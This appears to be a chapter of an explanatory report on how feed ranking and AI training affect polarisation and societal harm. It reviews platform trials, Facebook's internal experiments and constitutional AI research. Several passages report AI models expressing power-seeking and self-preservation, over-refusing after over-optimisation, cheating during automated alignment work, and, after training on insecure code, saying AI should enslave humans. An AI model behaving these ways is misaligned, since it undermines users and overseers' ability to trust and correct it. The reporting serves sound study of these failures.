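| Political variety | 1.51 | 1.35, 1.35, 1.31 | 1.56, 1.55, 1.43 |

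When two of the models ranked by history alone, they unintentionally moved problematic videos up the list. Adding the social goal moved these videos down with all three models, and with two of them the videos ended up well below their place in YouTube's own order. It also removed about half of the models' gain in topical relevance over YouTube. A platform that already ranks by personal history would therefore lose some relevance by adding the goal, but the results still matched people's topics slightly better than YouTube's order did.

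The request for variety had less effect. The social prompt produced more varied lists than the history prompt, but none of the three models' lists differed significantly in variety from YouTube's. The request therefore undid the narrowing caused by a language model's personalisation, but did not broaden what YouTube was already recommending.

The measure of problematic content is also rough. Two human annotators agreed only moderately about which videos were conspiratorial or extremist (0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini labelled the videos for the main results, and in a check against the final human labels, 38% of the videos it flagged were not problematic. The test shows what models would recommend, but nobody watched the reordered lists, so we don't know how viewers would respond.

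A prompt is easy to write and change, but it has no λ to set the trade-off between relevance and harm. That trade-off depends on the prompt's wording and on which model is used. The same prompt lowered the figure for problematic content to 0.43 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.24 with Sol, so a company that switched between them would change its policy on harmful content even if it kept the same prompt.

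## What have trials on real platforms found?

Changing what a feed shows can make people slightly less hostile towards the opposing party. Where researchers found an effect, it was about one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Several other feed changes had no measurable effect on hostility.

Jia and colleagues tested their harm score on a mock feed. In a field trial, people use their own feeds for days or months, where political posts are mixed with sport, jokes and family news. Some researchers run such trials with a platform's help, as a group of academics did with Meta in 2020. Others work without the platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear.

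### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used the eight anti-democratic attitudes from Jia's studies to score posts in people's real feeds. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension sent each batch of posts from X's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. A post with four or more counted as hostile.

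In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. Their feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, they added to another group's feeds hostile posts taken from other participants. Each experiment had its own control group.

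Before the change, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw. Ranking them lower cut exposure to them by 91%, while adding more of them raised it by 23%. The table shows differences from the control groups, with all ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
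| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The intervals for the two results after the experiment only narrowly exclude zero, but the results are similar in size and opposite in direction, so chance is a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect from the extension, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, and Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

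Jia's studies could not separate the effect of the harm score from that of dropping engagement ranking. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts and left the rest of X's ranking in place, so their results are better evidence that those posts matter. The effect of hostility is still hard to separate from that of politics in general, because a feed with fewer hostile posts also contains less politics.

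The effect on usage was small. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts in the 2024 version of their study. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with the cleaner feed spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X together. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between groups, and expert judges assessed the entries. The organisers tested three entries and two simpler algorithms of their own that use text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded the tests of those two.

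The trial covered 9,386 people and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the US election. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five rankers or the platforms' usual ranking:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also took points off for insults, threats, moral outrage and similar traits.
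- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, on topics similar to those already in the person's feed. These made up at most 15% of the feed.

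Some of these rankers only roughly implemented the ideas behind them. Diverse Approval favoured posts with a high score from the less enthusiastic party, as the minimum rule for bridging does, but the scores were GPT-4o-mini's estimates of how average Republicans and Democrats would respond. Nobody checked those estimates systematically, so a weak result for this ranker is little evidence against bridging based on real votes. The organisers also dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly measured comment length.

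Their main measure was an index of affective polarisation, which compares how warmly people feel towards each party's voters and how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers combined. The table gives polarisation and people's reported experiences in standard deviations, and time spent in minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

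| Ranker | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
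| All five pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

The index includes the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party, which narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. Taken alone, this change just misses significance at the 5% level, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own by similar amounts, although neither change was significant by itself. So roughly half of the narrowing may have come from people liking their own party less, rather than from disliking the other party less.

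General trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had preregistered this measure as a secondary outcome. They found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence.

Add News was designed to raise news knowledge but had no significant effect on it. The knowledge test asked people to judge whether five recent headlines were true, which may be too crude to detect modest learning. Add News was also one of the two rankers that significantly reduced polarisation. This is plausible, because an earlier field experiment found a similar small effect when it asked users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side. But Stray and colleagues made 40 comparisons between individual rankers and the control group on survey outcomes. Five were significant,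 and chance alone would produce about two, so the ordering of the rankers is much less certain than it appears in the table. The two bridging rankers, for example, did not differ significantly from each other.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The decline was largest with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike posts that contradict their expectations, and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones people valued. The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. The decline is about three times its standard error (its margin of uncertainty),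 while the fall in polarisation is a little over twice its standard error.

### Did people use the platforms less?

In the pooled results, participants spent about 7% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Reddit, but 11% more on X. The absolute changes were small because participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit in the browser that the extension could reach. If X had already been showing people the posts most likely to keep them there, their time on it should have fallen. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform has to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

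The pooled time figures probably cover only two of the five rankers. They match the combined estimates for the two bridging rankers to within 0.001 minutes on all three platforms, whereas a simple average of the five separate estimates would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The other three rankers were probably left out because they started about a month later, so the pooled model had no control users to compare them with. The separate estimates avoid this problem, and they differ a lot. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth. The claim that social benefits need not reduce platform usage therefore holds for some rankers on X, but is weaker than the pooled figures suggest.

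### Who stayed in the trial, and what pooling can show

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension. Only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and joined the sample. Just before the election, 5,700 people completed a follow-up survey, and 3,739 completed another in January. The researchers had planned for up to 12,000 in January.

People dropped out at about the same rate under every ranker as in the control group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results may not apply to everyone, since the people who remained were willing to let researchers record their feeds for months, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Losing so many answers also made small effects harder to detect.

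The survey results reflect less than six months of exposure. The two bridging rankers began in early September. The other three began in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. Most of the follow-up answers came from the survey before the election, when these three had been changing Facebook feeds for only a week or two. By the January survey, people had used the rankers for three to four months. Stray and colleagues argue that they probably measured the rankers' settled effect, because users take about three months to adapt to a new ranking. This is reasonable for the January answers but not for the earlier ones.

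The plan that the researchers registered before the trial included pooling all five rankers. Pooling gives more statistical power and tests whether informed researchers can reduce polarisation by changing a feed, but it doesn't show which ranker a platform should adopt. The plan also listed ten main outcomes. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one outcome would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates for all five rankers point towards less polarisation, which is reassuring, though less so than if they came from five separate trials, because all five share one control group.

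It is also unclear which platform produced the effect. Among people who had not used X before the rankers started, the fall in polarisation was 0.015 standard deviations and not significant. But when the researchers excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the fall was 0.027, the same as in the full sample.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. Less polarised users tend to like and share less polarising posts, which would improve other people's feeds. If constructive posts reached more people, politicians and publishers would have a reason to write more of them. The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. The point about phones is the safest because it requires only more of the same exposure. The other two depend on how millions of people would respond, and writers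 might just imitate whatever the classifiers reward.

### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta had earlier tested much larger groups and found no effect on polarisation. Meta paid the research costs but could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 American users between September and December 2020. For a random group, Facebook ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, and the share of such posts in users' feeds fell from about 54% to 36%. Posts from the other side increased only modestly, because most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning. Users saw less uncivil language, but their affective polarisation, political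 views and belief in false claims did not measurably change.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranking on Facebook and Instagram with date order. They had predicted that this would reduce affective polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43% and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%. After three months, polarisation had not significantly changed.

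A third study removed most reshared posts for three months. People saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political advertisements didn't affect polarisation either.

These results do not contradict the smaller effect that Stray and colleagues found. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is over four times the pooled fall in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If people's ratings varied as much in 2020 as in that later trial, the researchers could not rule out that the gap between the parties narrowed by up to about four degrees.

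Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, criticised the studies' timing in an interview reported by Stars and Stripes (2023). She said that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups that could fill even a date-ordered feed with harmful posts, and that Facebook had already introduced some of its strongest election protections. Facebook added another such measure during the studies. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a few days after the election the company gave more weight to its ratings of news publishers' quality, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. If the control groups got this change, the researchers were comparing their new feeds with an unusually calm version of Facebook.

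### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta studies tested the effects of switching off a ranking algorithm for people who were used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study after about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could also study the effects of switching the algorithm on.

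Affective polarisation did not change. But people who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall measure of political attitudes. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

The researchers traced part of this difference to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing if they turned the algorithm off. In the chronological feeds these people would see, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological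 setting.

This may help to explain the Meta results, because removing an algorithm cannot show what effect it had when people first used it. It also matters for repeated patching, which works only if restoring the old system undoes the damage. Here, restoring date order for seven weeks did not noticeably change people's politics. However, the comparison is weaker because people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and followed the news more. They may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how strongly they react to new content.

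### Why the results differ

| Trial | What changed | For how long | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Date order instead of the algorithm | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | No measurable change |
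| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 91% fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X | Five rankers | Up to 4 months | Gap between the parties about 1.5 degrees smaller |

The trials most likely got different results because they changed different things. The three without an effect altered who people heard from or the order of posts, and hostile content changed only as a side effect. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts directly, from feeds that had many of them. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of a feed, and cutting 91% of them removed nearly ten posts in every hundred. On Facebook, uncivil posts were only 3.2% of the average feed, so switching to date order removed between one and two in every hundred posts, and it added nearly two from untrustworthy sources. The definitions of "hostile" and "uncivil" differ,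 but the difference in the share of posts removed is large. Political content also made up about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw, compared with 7% for the typical Facebook user.

The shortest trial found the clearest effect, so trial length does not explain the pattern, though it may affect the size of the effect. Piccardi's 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray's 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side, so the two results may be less similar than Stray and colleagues suggest. If half of Stray's change came from people cooling towards their own side, warmth towards the other side rose by only about 0.7 degrees. This could be because effects fade over the weeks, or because the rankers removed less hostility. Stray and colleagues also put questions in people's feeds once a week, which might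 have shown the change over time, but few people answered and the differences were not significant.

The trials changed only the participants' feeds, although some other users had chosen a changed feed themselves. Politicians and publishers kept writing for the usual rankings, and participants still met people whose feeds had not changed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes that the Meta study of date order therefore could not capture how ranking changes what people post. Like the A/B test in the town example, these trials provide fairly little evidence about what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) and several other studies use simulation to approach that question.

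The platforms may also differ. Beckwith quotes a commentary on Piccardi's trial in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago might not be relevant to X today.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" model

A platform can change feeds for everyone, but it has to decide how much usage to give up. Facebook faced this choice in 2020 with its "P(Bad for the World)" project, where P stands for probability. Roose and colleagues reported on the project from internal documents and interviews.

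Facebook asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower in the feed.

In the first experiment, objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The company's executives closely watch the number of these visits, which it calls sessions. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

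The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in people's feeds, and neither visits nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this version. The short account by Bernstein and colleagues, in which Facebook cancelled the change, is therefore true only of the strong version.

Facebook in effect reduced the penalty weight λ until the measured drop in visits disappeared. That amounts to treating visits as a constraint and reducing harm only as far as the constraint allowed. A company that put society first would instead set a limit on harm and accept whatever number of visits remained. Facebook's spokesman disputed that usage decided such questions. He said the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the reporters had no authority over these decisions.

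The experiments show that users' own judgements of which posts harm society are a usable signal. The reported results cover the visibility of posts and people's use of Facebook, so they do not show whether demoting those posts made anyone less hostile or more trusting. The survey question also lets each user decide what "bad for the world" means, so a partisan could apply it to accurate news about their own side.

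The episode and the later trials suggest that the effect on usage depends on the change and the platform. Facebook lost visits in its own strong test, and Stray's participants spent less time on Facebook under four of the five rankers, and the drop was significant under three. On X, two of the rankers significantly increased the time people spent. A loss too small for outside researchers to detect can still matter to a company that sells advertising.

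### How large are the effects?

The gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. At that rate, the 1.5-degree reduction in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would reverse two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues compare their 2.1-degree effect to about three years of change.

These comparisons make small effects sound larger than they are. The average gap among Stray's participants was about 40 degrees, so the rankers closed less than 4% of it. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true effect could be anything from zero to five years' worth of the trend. The shift happens only once, so if the old trend continued at the same rate, the gap would return to its original size in two and a half years. The trend began well before social media feeds existed, so feeds cannot be its only cause, and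 better ranking is unlikely to reverse all of it.

Other ways of reducing hostility have larger immediate effects. Stray and colleagues cite a review of such methods that found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees, more than three times the improvement they found. But most of those methods were single sessions, and the review raised doubts about whether the benefits last and whether anyone could deliver them to a whole country. A platform can apply a new ranking to all its users at once and keep it running, which could make a small effect worthwhile, but the company has to be willing to keep it. After the 2020 election, some Facebook employees asked whether the calmer feed could stay, and the executive in charge of that work said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

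## Can a language model be trained against a broad harm?

A language model writes its own text, whereas a feed can only rearrange posts that other people have written, so the model's developers can try to train it to avoid a harm. They can train it to keep a numerical score for the harm low, or describe the harm in words and have another model judge its answers by that description. Both methods change how models write. It is much less clear that either reduces harm to society, because researchers have mostly tested the text and not its effects on people.

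### One reward for engagement and one for low polarisation

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, trained a model to rewrite newspaper articles so that they would hold readers' attention without becoming much more polarising. They first had GPT-4o-mini score 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10, once for engagement and once for political divisiveness. On about 1,000 articles, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation.

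Among articles on similar topics, polarisation was about one point higher, on average, for each extra point of engagement. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to make the articles more engaging, average engagement rose from 7.68 to 8.99 and average polarisation from 5.53 to 5.89.

They therefore trained a model of their own on both qualities:

maximise: w × (reward for low polarisation) + (1 − w) × (reward for engagement) − β × (distance from the starting model)

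The weight w sets how much polarisation matters, and the last term is the usual charge for drifting. The training had three steps:

1. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to imitate the more engaging rewrites. This gave them the starting model.
2. They took pairs of rewrites, counted the less polarising one as the winner, and learned a polarisation reward from these results.
3. They trained the starting model on pairs in which the more engaging rewrite won, but adjusted each win for the difference in polarisation reward.

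Suppose that w is 0.5 and that one rewrite scores 2 points above another on engagement but 1.6 points below it on low polarisation. Its combined score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points higher, so the training favours it only slightly.

The table shows how the new versions differed from the original articles, according to Google's Gemini. The researchers also tried a different starting model, which had learned to imitate less polarising rewrites.

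| Starting model had learned to be | Then trained for | Engagement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More engaging | Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| More engaging | Both, with equal weights | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Less polarising | Low polarisation only | −3.24 | −3.29 |
| Less polarising | Both | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.78 |

With the more engaging starting model, adding the second reward reduced the gain in engagement by 17% and the rise in polarisation by 54%. The model did this mainly by using less provocative language and presenting more balanced perspectives, which affect polarisation more than engagement. For example, one article reported that the White House had plenty of coronavirus tests while the Senate did not. The version trained only for engagement called a doctor's warning a "chilling message", while the version trained on both rewards used the milder phrase "stark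 divide".

Further increases in w gave a worse trade-off. Across nine models with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the trend was a fall of about 0.6 points in polarisation and 1.1 in engagement. The choice of starting model seems to have mattered more, because only the less polarising one led to articles less polarising than the originals.

These results are good evidence that developers can train a model to trade one quality of a text against another. Evaluations by another language model and by people gave consistent results. But "polarisation" here means political slant, which for this newspaper mostly meant leaning further left, and the purpose was to keep articles close to the paper's editorial stance. A highly partisan newspaper could use the same method to stay as partisan as it is. Cheng and colleagues scored articles rather than readers, so they do not show whether reading one made anyone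 more or less hostile. If many newspapers adopted the equal-weights model from the second row, the news as a whole would become more slanted than it is now, even though the second reward would have limited the increase at each paper.

### How training on written principles works

Social fragmentation is harder to score than the slant of an article, so some developers describe what they want in ordinary language. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its version of this constitutional AI, and the constitution is the set of written principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, set out the procedure in five steps:

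1. The developers write questions that might draw out a bad behaviour, or have a language model write them.
2. A model writes two answers to each question.
3. A second model reads the question, both answers and one of the principles, and gives the probability that each answer fits the principle better.
4. The developers train a preference model, which is another name for a reward model, to reproduce these judgements.
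5. They use reinforcement learning to make the assistant's answers score highly with the preference model.

If the second model gives one answer an 80% chance of being better, the preference model learns to score that answer about 1.4 points above the other, by the Bradley–Terry rule described earlier. People write the principles, but nobody has to read and label thousands of harmful answers.

The principles are written in words, but training still optimises the assistant for a numerical score from a preference model. Any flaw in that model can therefore cause the same problems as a flaw in a reward model trained on human choices, and patching the flaw can have the same side effects.

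### "Do what's best for humanity" against a list

In 2023 Kundu and colleagues tested whether a single broad principle could replace a list of specific ones. They chose five traits that might be dangerous in a more powerful system: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; a taste for risk; and insistence on having its own identity. They wrote four specific principles against each trait, and nine wordings of one general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". One wording was a question about which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

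Kundu and colleagues first compared how well the resulting preference models recognised bad answers, using nine sets of about 1,000 questions. The specific principles produced the best results on average. The general principle came close on several traits but did poorly on insistence on identity, where the model trained with it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. Two of the preference models learned from the same questions and answers and differed only in their principles, so differences between their scores on this test can be attributed to the principles.

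A preference model trained on the general principle was better than the specific version at identifying ordinary harm, such as toxic language or illegal advice. The test used 500 pairs of answers for which four people had agreed on the less harmful one. The general-principle model also beat one trained on human judgements of harm, although its own training questions were about traits such as power-seeking.

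However, of the five model sizes tested, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reliably recognised the nine traits. This limitation probably matters less now, because models have improved so much since 2023.

The researchers then trained complete assistants, comparing the general principle with Anthropic's existing constitution, which targeted ordinary harms. They did not train an assistant on the specific principles for the five traits. The two assistants trained on the general principle were significantly less inclined to seek power, wealth or their own survival, or to coordinate with other AI systems. The better of the two was as helpful as the assistant trained on the existing constitution, and people who chatted with both judged it nearly as harmless. The general principle therefore covered behaviour that the existing constitution had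 missed, but the experiment does not show how a complete assistant trained on it would compare with one trained on principles written specifically for that behaviour.

The general principle also had side effects. One assistant trained without human ratings of helpfulness performed best after about 250 training steps, then became evasive. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it said that it could not advise on complex questions and that the user should consult human experts. This answer is harmless but unhelpful, which looks like the result of over-optimising a principle about avoiding threats. Adding human ratings of helpfulness prevented the problem.

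Both assistants trained on the general principle also answered "No" to nearly every question about whether they would make a given statement. For instance, they would not endorse welcoming immigrants, because they would not take any position. Kundu and colleagues concluded that questions in this format were not very useful for evaluating these assistants. This habit could also explain some of the improvement on other tests, since a model that never expresses wishes would not say it wants power.

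The most serious problem with training against a broad harm is that the model has to interpret the principle. Kundu and colleagues expect its interpretation to depend on its training data and to vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, adds that developers may find the resulting bias hard to detect before they release the model. For example, a model told to do what is best for humanity might favour either a single national debate or separate forums for marginalised groups. Its developers would not have made that choice and might not know the model had made it.

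### What developers now write about harm to society

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's current constitution, was published in January 2026. It explains its reasoning at length and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping with a biological weapons attack, and otherwise the model is meant to weigh considerations case by case.

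One part of the document concerns damage to the structures that support public debate, collective decisions and self-government. The first of its two examples is illegitimate power. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could do their work instead. Askell and Carlsmith therefore want the model to refuse to help, as a conscientious soldier or official might, even if Anthropic asks. The model should judge the legitimacy of an attempt to gain power by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the powerful to account, and whether they are acting openly.

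The second example is people's ability to think for themselves. The model should not manipulate anyone, and one warning sign of manipulation is an attempt to influence someone in a way the model would not be comfortable disclosing. It should also not encourage people to depend on it more than its reliability justifies. On political questions, it should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions to itself unless someone asks. Businesses that build products on the model can change some of these defaults.

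Most of this works like a constraint. Askell and Carlsmith mainly want the model to avoid taking part in such harms, though they also allow it to give some weight to protecting good institutions. The most flagrant attempts to seize power are absolutely prohibited, but otherwise there is no measured limit, so the model has to judge how much harm is too much.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) emphasises users' freedom to explore and debate ideas, with guardrails against real harm. A version of the Spec from later that year also ruled out using the company's models for large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the document to the wider aim of preventing a few people from controlling AI or keeping its benefits for themselves. Anthropic shares this concern about power,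 but it writes more in its own document about which requests the model should refuse, while OpenAI stresses wide access to AI.

The published evidence that these documents have an effect is thin. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce examples and to rank answers. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. It also admits that Claude does not always behave as the constitution describes, and promises to report the differences. Early results that OpenAI published in 2025 showed its models following the Spec better than they had the previous May.

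That kind of test measures whether answers match a document. To learn what effect the passage on societal structures has, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the two, as Kundu and colleagues did with their principles. No such comparison seems to be public.

### Does good conduct spread as bad conduct does?

A broad principle can only work if training on some situations changes behaviour in others, because no set of training questions will cover every way of harming a society. There is striking evidence that bad behaviour can spread this way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, while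 the original model almost never did. They called this emergent misalignment.

When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the model wrote the same kind of code but did not start behaving badly in other tasks. This suggests that the model had learned something about the character of someone who would write such code, as well as how to write it.

Askell and Carlsmith have a similar worry about well-meant rules. If developers trained a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did not serve the person, the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. This example is part of their case for explaining principles instead of imposing rules, but they offer it as an illustration and do not report an experiment on it.

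Some results suggest that good conduct generalises too. The preference model that Kundu and colleagues trained against five traits also learned to give lower scores to expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, which its principles did not cover. The general principle improved detection of ordinary harm. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse emergent misalignment, although restoring good conduct that a model has recently lost may be easier than teaching it something new.

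Other results suggest the opposite. The assistant trained on Anthropic's older constitution had learned to avoid ordinary harms, but it still suggested building up its own power when a user asked how it would protect something it needed to survive. As the preference models for the five traits grew larger and better at recognising those traits, they became less accurate at recognising ordinary harm.

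The direction of spread is therefore hard to predict. Good conduct can carry over to related behaviour, but developers would have to test whether a model trained to be polite, honest and harmless to its users is also careful about, say, the quality of public debate.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Specific failures are easier to test for than a broad harm. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to correct ten such failures, including deception, flattery, privacy violations, made-up claims and reward hacking. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten.

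The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five on one failure at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a program that used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result. The agents then shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, combined using a geometric mean. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%, and if the third benchmark did not improve at all, the score would be zero. The agents therefore had to improve results on every benchmark. They also had to avoid significantly damaging the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

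The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. On deception, the agents closed 85% of it on average, while methods proposed by experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their ideas after seeing the scores, which the researchers could not do. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflates it a little.

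The improvements extended beyond what the agents had optimised for. All ten appeared on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and most appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In separate week-long runs on two much larger models, the agents reduced all ten failures together, which is some evidence against bias substitution among them.

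When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Several different measures of deception together came closer to capturing deception itself. Training a model against social fragmentation would probably require a similar collection of measures, but no comparable ones exist at present.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark can show whether a correction works without relying on fallible human judgement. Even with clear benchmarks, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents take over safety research more broadly, researchers could come to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work. This mistake seems especially likely with harm to society, because an error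 might take years to show up.

Anthropic acknowledges that the ten failures are narrower than the problems of models in public use. For example, the experiment did not measure political bias, which is probably one of the easier society-related qualities to test. It also did not check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because that training can teach a model to produce whatever its grader rewards.

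### Testing a model's effect on society

These tests all score what a model writes: articles in the news study, answers in Kundu and colleagues' study, and both answers and simulated conversations in the August experiment. A model could do well on all of them and still leave people in a country with less news in common, because that depends on what millions of people read and stop reading.

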